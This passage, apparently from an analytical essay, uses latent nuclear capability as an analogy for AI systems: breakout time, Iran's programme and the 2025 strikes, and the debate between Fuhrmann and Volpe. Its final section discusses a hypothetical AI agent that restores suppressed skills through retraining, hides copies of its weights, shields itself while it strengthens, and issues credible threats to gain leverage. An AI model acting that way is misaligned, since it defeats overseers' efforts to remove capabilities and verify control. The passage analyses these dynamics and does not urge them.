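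South Korea had less to bargain with in the 1970s, when it was still trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States responded by pressuring Seoul, and its ambassador wanted to warn the South Korean government that the whole security relationship was at stake.

The evidence for West Germany is less direct. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) names West Germany and Japan as allies that used the prospect of a bomb to influence Washington during the Cold War. He finds that the United States stations more troops in allied countries as their nuclear capabilities mature. That may show leverage, but a growing foreign threat could also prompt an ally to develop nuclear technology and the United States to send troops.

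Fuhrmann disagrees with Volpe about the upper limit. He thinks being technologically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence, as long as the state can reassure others that it isn't determined to build one. They may disagree partly because Fuhrmann studies deterrence and Volpe studies how states extract concessions, which probably takes more leverage than persuading a rival to leave things as they are.

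### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It is the closest public equivalent to an estimate of how soon A could restore its skill.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, supply most of the data. They weigh and sample a country's enriched uranium and count its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich it. Governments and independent analysts then calculate how long those centrifuges would take to enrich that uranium to about 90%.

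The calculation uses separative work, a standard measure of enrichment effort. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing that amount at 90% enrichment takes about 5,400 units of separative work from natural uranium but only about 60 from uranium already enriched to 60%, so a state with a stock at 60% has done about 99% of the work. A plant that can do 3,000 units a year would need almost two years from natural uranium and about a week from 60%.

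Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, writes that in October 2023 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State put the time at one to two weeks. But a state still has to turn the uranium into a weapon, and in June 2025 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran might need a few months to a year to have a bomb. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the time needed to make the uranium as the time needed to have a bomb. B could make a similar mistake if it measured how quickly A's test scores recover and assumed that A could attack just as soon.

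### Iran's failed deterrent

Brewer, a former official at the US National Security Council, argues that Iran's leaders first saw their nuclear programme as an asset and later as a liability. In November 2023 and March 2024, the United States avoided a formal censure of Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding the programme. In April 2024, Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time. While Iran waited for Israel's response, a senior Iranian commander warned that an attack on the nuclear sites could lead Iran to rethink its policy against building a bomb.

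Iran's other defences then collapsed. Israel destroyed about two-thirds of the rockets and missiles held by Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and all of Iran's most capable air-defence systems. As the danger increased, Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats, while Iranian scientists quietly continued research that would shorten the time needed to build a bomb. American and Israeli intelligence detected this research, and it became a major reason for Israel's attack in June 2025. The United States then bombed Iran's underground enrichment plants. The strikes set the programme back significantly, but Iran's uranium enriched to 60% survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

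Brewer concludes that Iran was militarily weak and had a programme advanced enough to worry its enemies but vulnerable enough to attack. This fits the logic of preventive attack, in which a party is in most danger when it is weak now but could soon be strong. Israel also probably had good enough intelligence to expect to stop a dash for a bomb in time. Latency was one cause of the attack, but American support was also crucial. In 2024, when Washington urged restraint, Israel had left the main nuclear sites alone.

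Whether Iran counts against Fuhrmann's theory depends on what restraint means. Brewer says Iran arguably met all three conditions, since it could make fissile material, the stakes were high, and American and Israeli intelligence agreed that its leader had not ordered a bomb. But two months before the strikes, Fuhrmann had warned that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build one. If restraint depends on what rivals believe, the attack fits his theory. But the theory is then hard to test, because almost any preventive attack suggests that the attacker did not believe in the other side's restraint. Fuhrmann also predicts that the benefits of latency will be small and unreliable, so a single failure doesn't refute his theory.

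In February 2026, Israel and the United States began a larger war that aimed to topple Iran's government. Global Security Review's *The Iran War and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that Washington and Tehran agreed in mid-June on a framework for ending it. Iran's leaders have meanwhile been debating whether to build a bomb after all, according to Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*

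The strikes also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. As of November 2026, the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025, so nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time with much confidence.

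In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann reassessed his argument and kept the same three conditions. He still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed, because they can make fissile material and few observers think they are racing to build a bomb. None of them has had to rely on latency in a war, so their cases are a weaker test of the theory than Iran's.

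### What carries over to AI systems

The lesson about present weakness applies well to AI systems. A needs enough strength to protect itself while it retrains, just as Iran needed missiles and air defences to protect its programme. If retraining takes an hour, A needs that protection for much less time than a state building a bomb. But an hour may still be too long if B attacks as soon as it learns of the skill.

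A rival must also know about a latent capability to be deterred by it. Making the capability known is harder for A than for a near-nuclear state, because an enrichment plant is large and expensive, while suppressed skills are invisible and common. Only seven of the 18 countries that tried to develop uranium-enrichment centrifuges succeeded, so a working plant is strong evidence of a state's ability and determination. A suppressed skill is little evidence of A's determination, since it may just be left over from ordinary training.

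Weights are much easier to hide than nuclear material. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 3 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. B can't count on destroying every copy, which should make an attack less attractive. But B could still attack the hardware A needs for retraining, or fight to settle the dispute before A gets stronger. Iran's enemies attacked even though some of its uranium was likely to survive.

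Volpe's problem of making promises believable is probably worse for AI systems. Inspectors can seal a store of uranium and check later that nobody has opened it, but B can't confirm that A's firm has no hidden copy of the weights. Some suppressed skills also return after a very short training run. An agent with such a skill can easily make a believable threat but will struggle to convince B that it won't retrain after a deal.

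One remedy is to bargain over realization time. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium, which lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year by American estimates. Iran kept its knowledge, but other states would have had more time to respond. A and B could similarly limit A's access to hardware or remove the skill more thoroughly, though B would find either hard to verify.

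B would find A's breakout time harder to estimate than analysts find a state's. The physics of enrichment sets a minimum amount of work, and inspectors can measure the stock and the machines. No comparable law sets a minimum amount of training for A. If B retrains a copy of A in ten hours, B learns that ten hours can be enough. Someone with a better method or better data might do it in one, so B can't count on ten hours' warning.

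A's threats are believable in smaller disputes than a state's because they cost less to carry out. The United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996, and states rarely give up a bomb once they have it. A, by contrast, may be able to restore a skill for very little money and suppress it again afterwards. It could therefore credibly threaten to retrain over a minor dispute, comparable to a brief airspace violation between states.

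Deterrence by doubt carries over less well to AI systems, because few AI skills could do as much damage as a nuclear weapon. In the earlier example of a single final offer, B makes the higher offer only if it puts the chance that A is strong above 60%. If conflict with a strong A left B with a loss of 10, the higher offer would be better once that chance exceeded about 3%. A slight suspicion may therefore be enough to deter an attack on a state that might have a bomb, but it probably won't change B's offer when the skill A may have restored is ordinary hacking.
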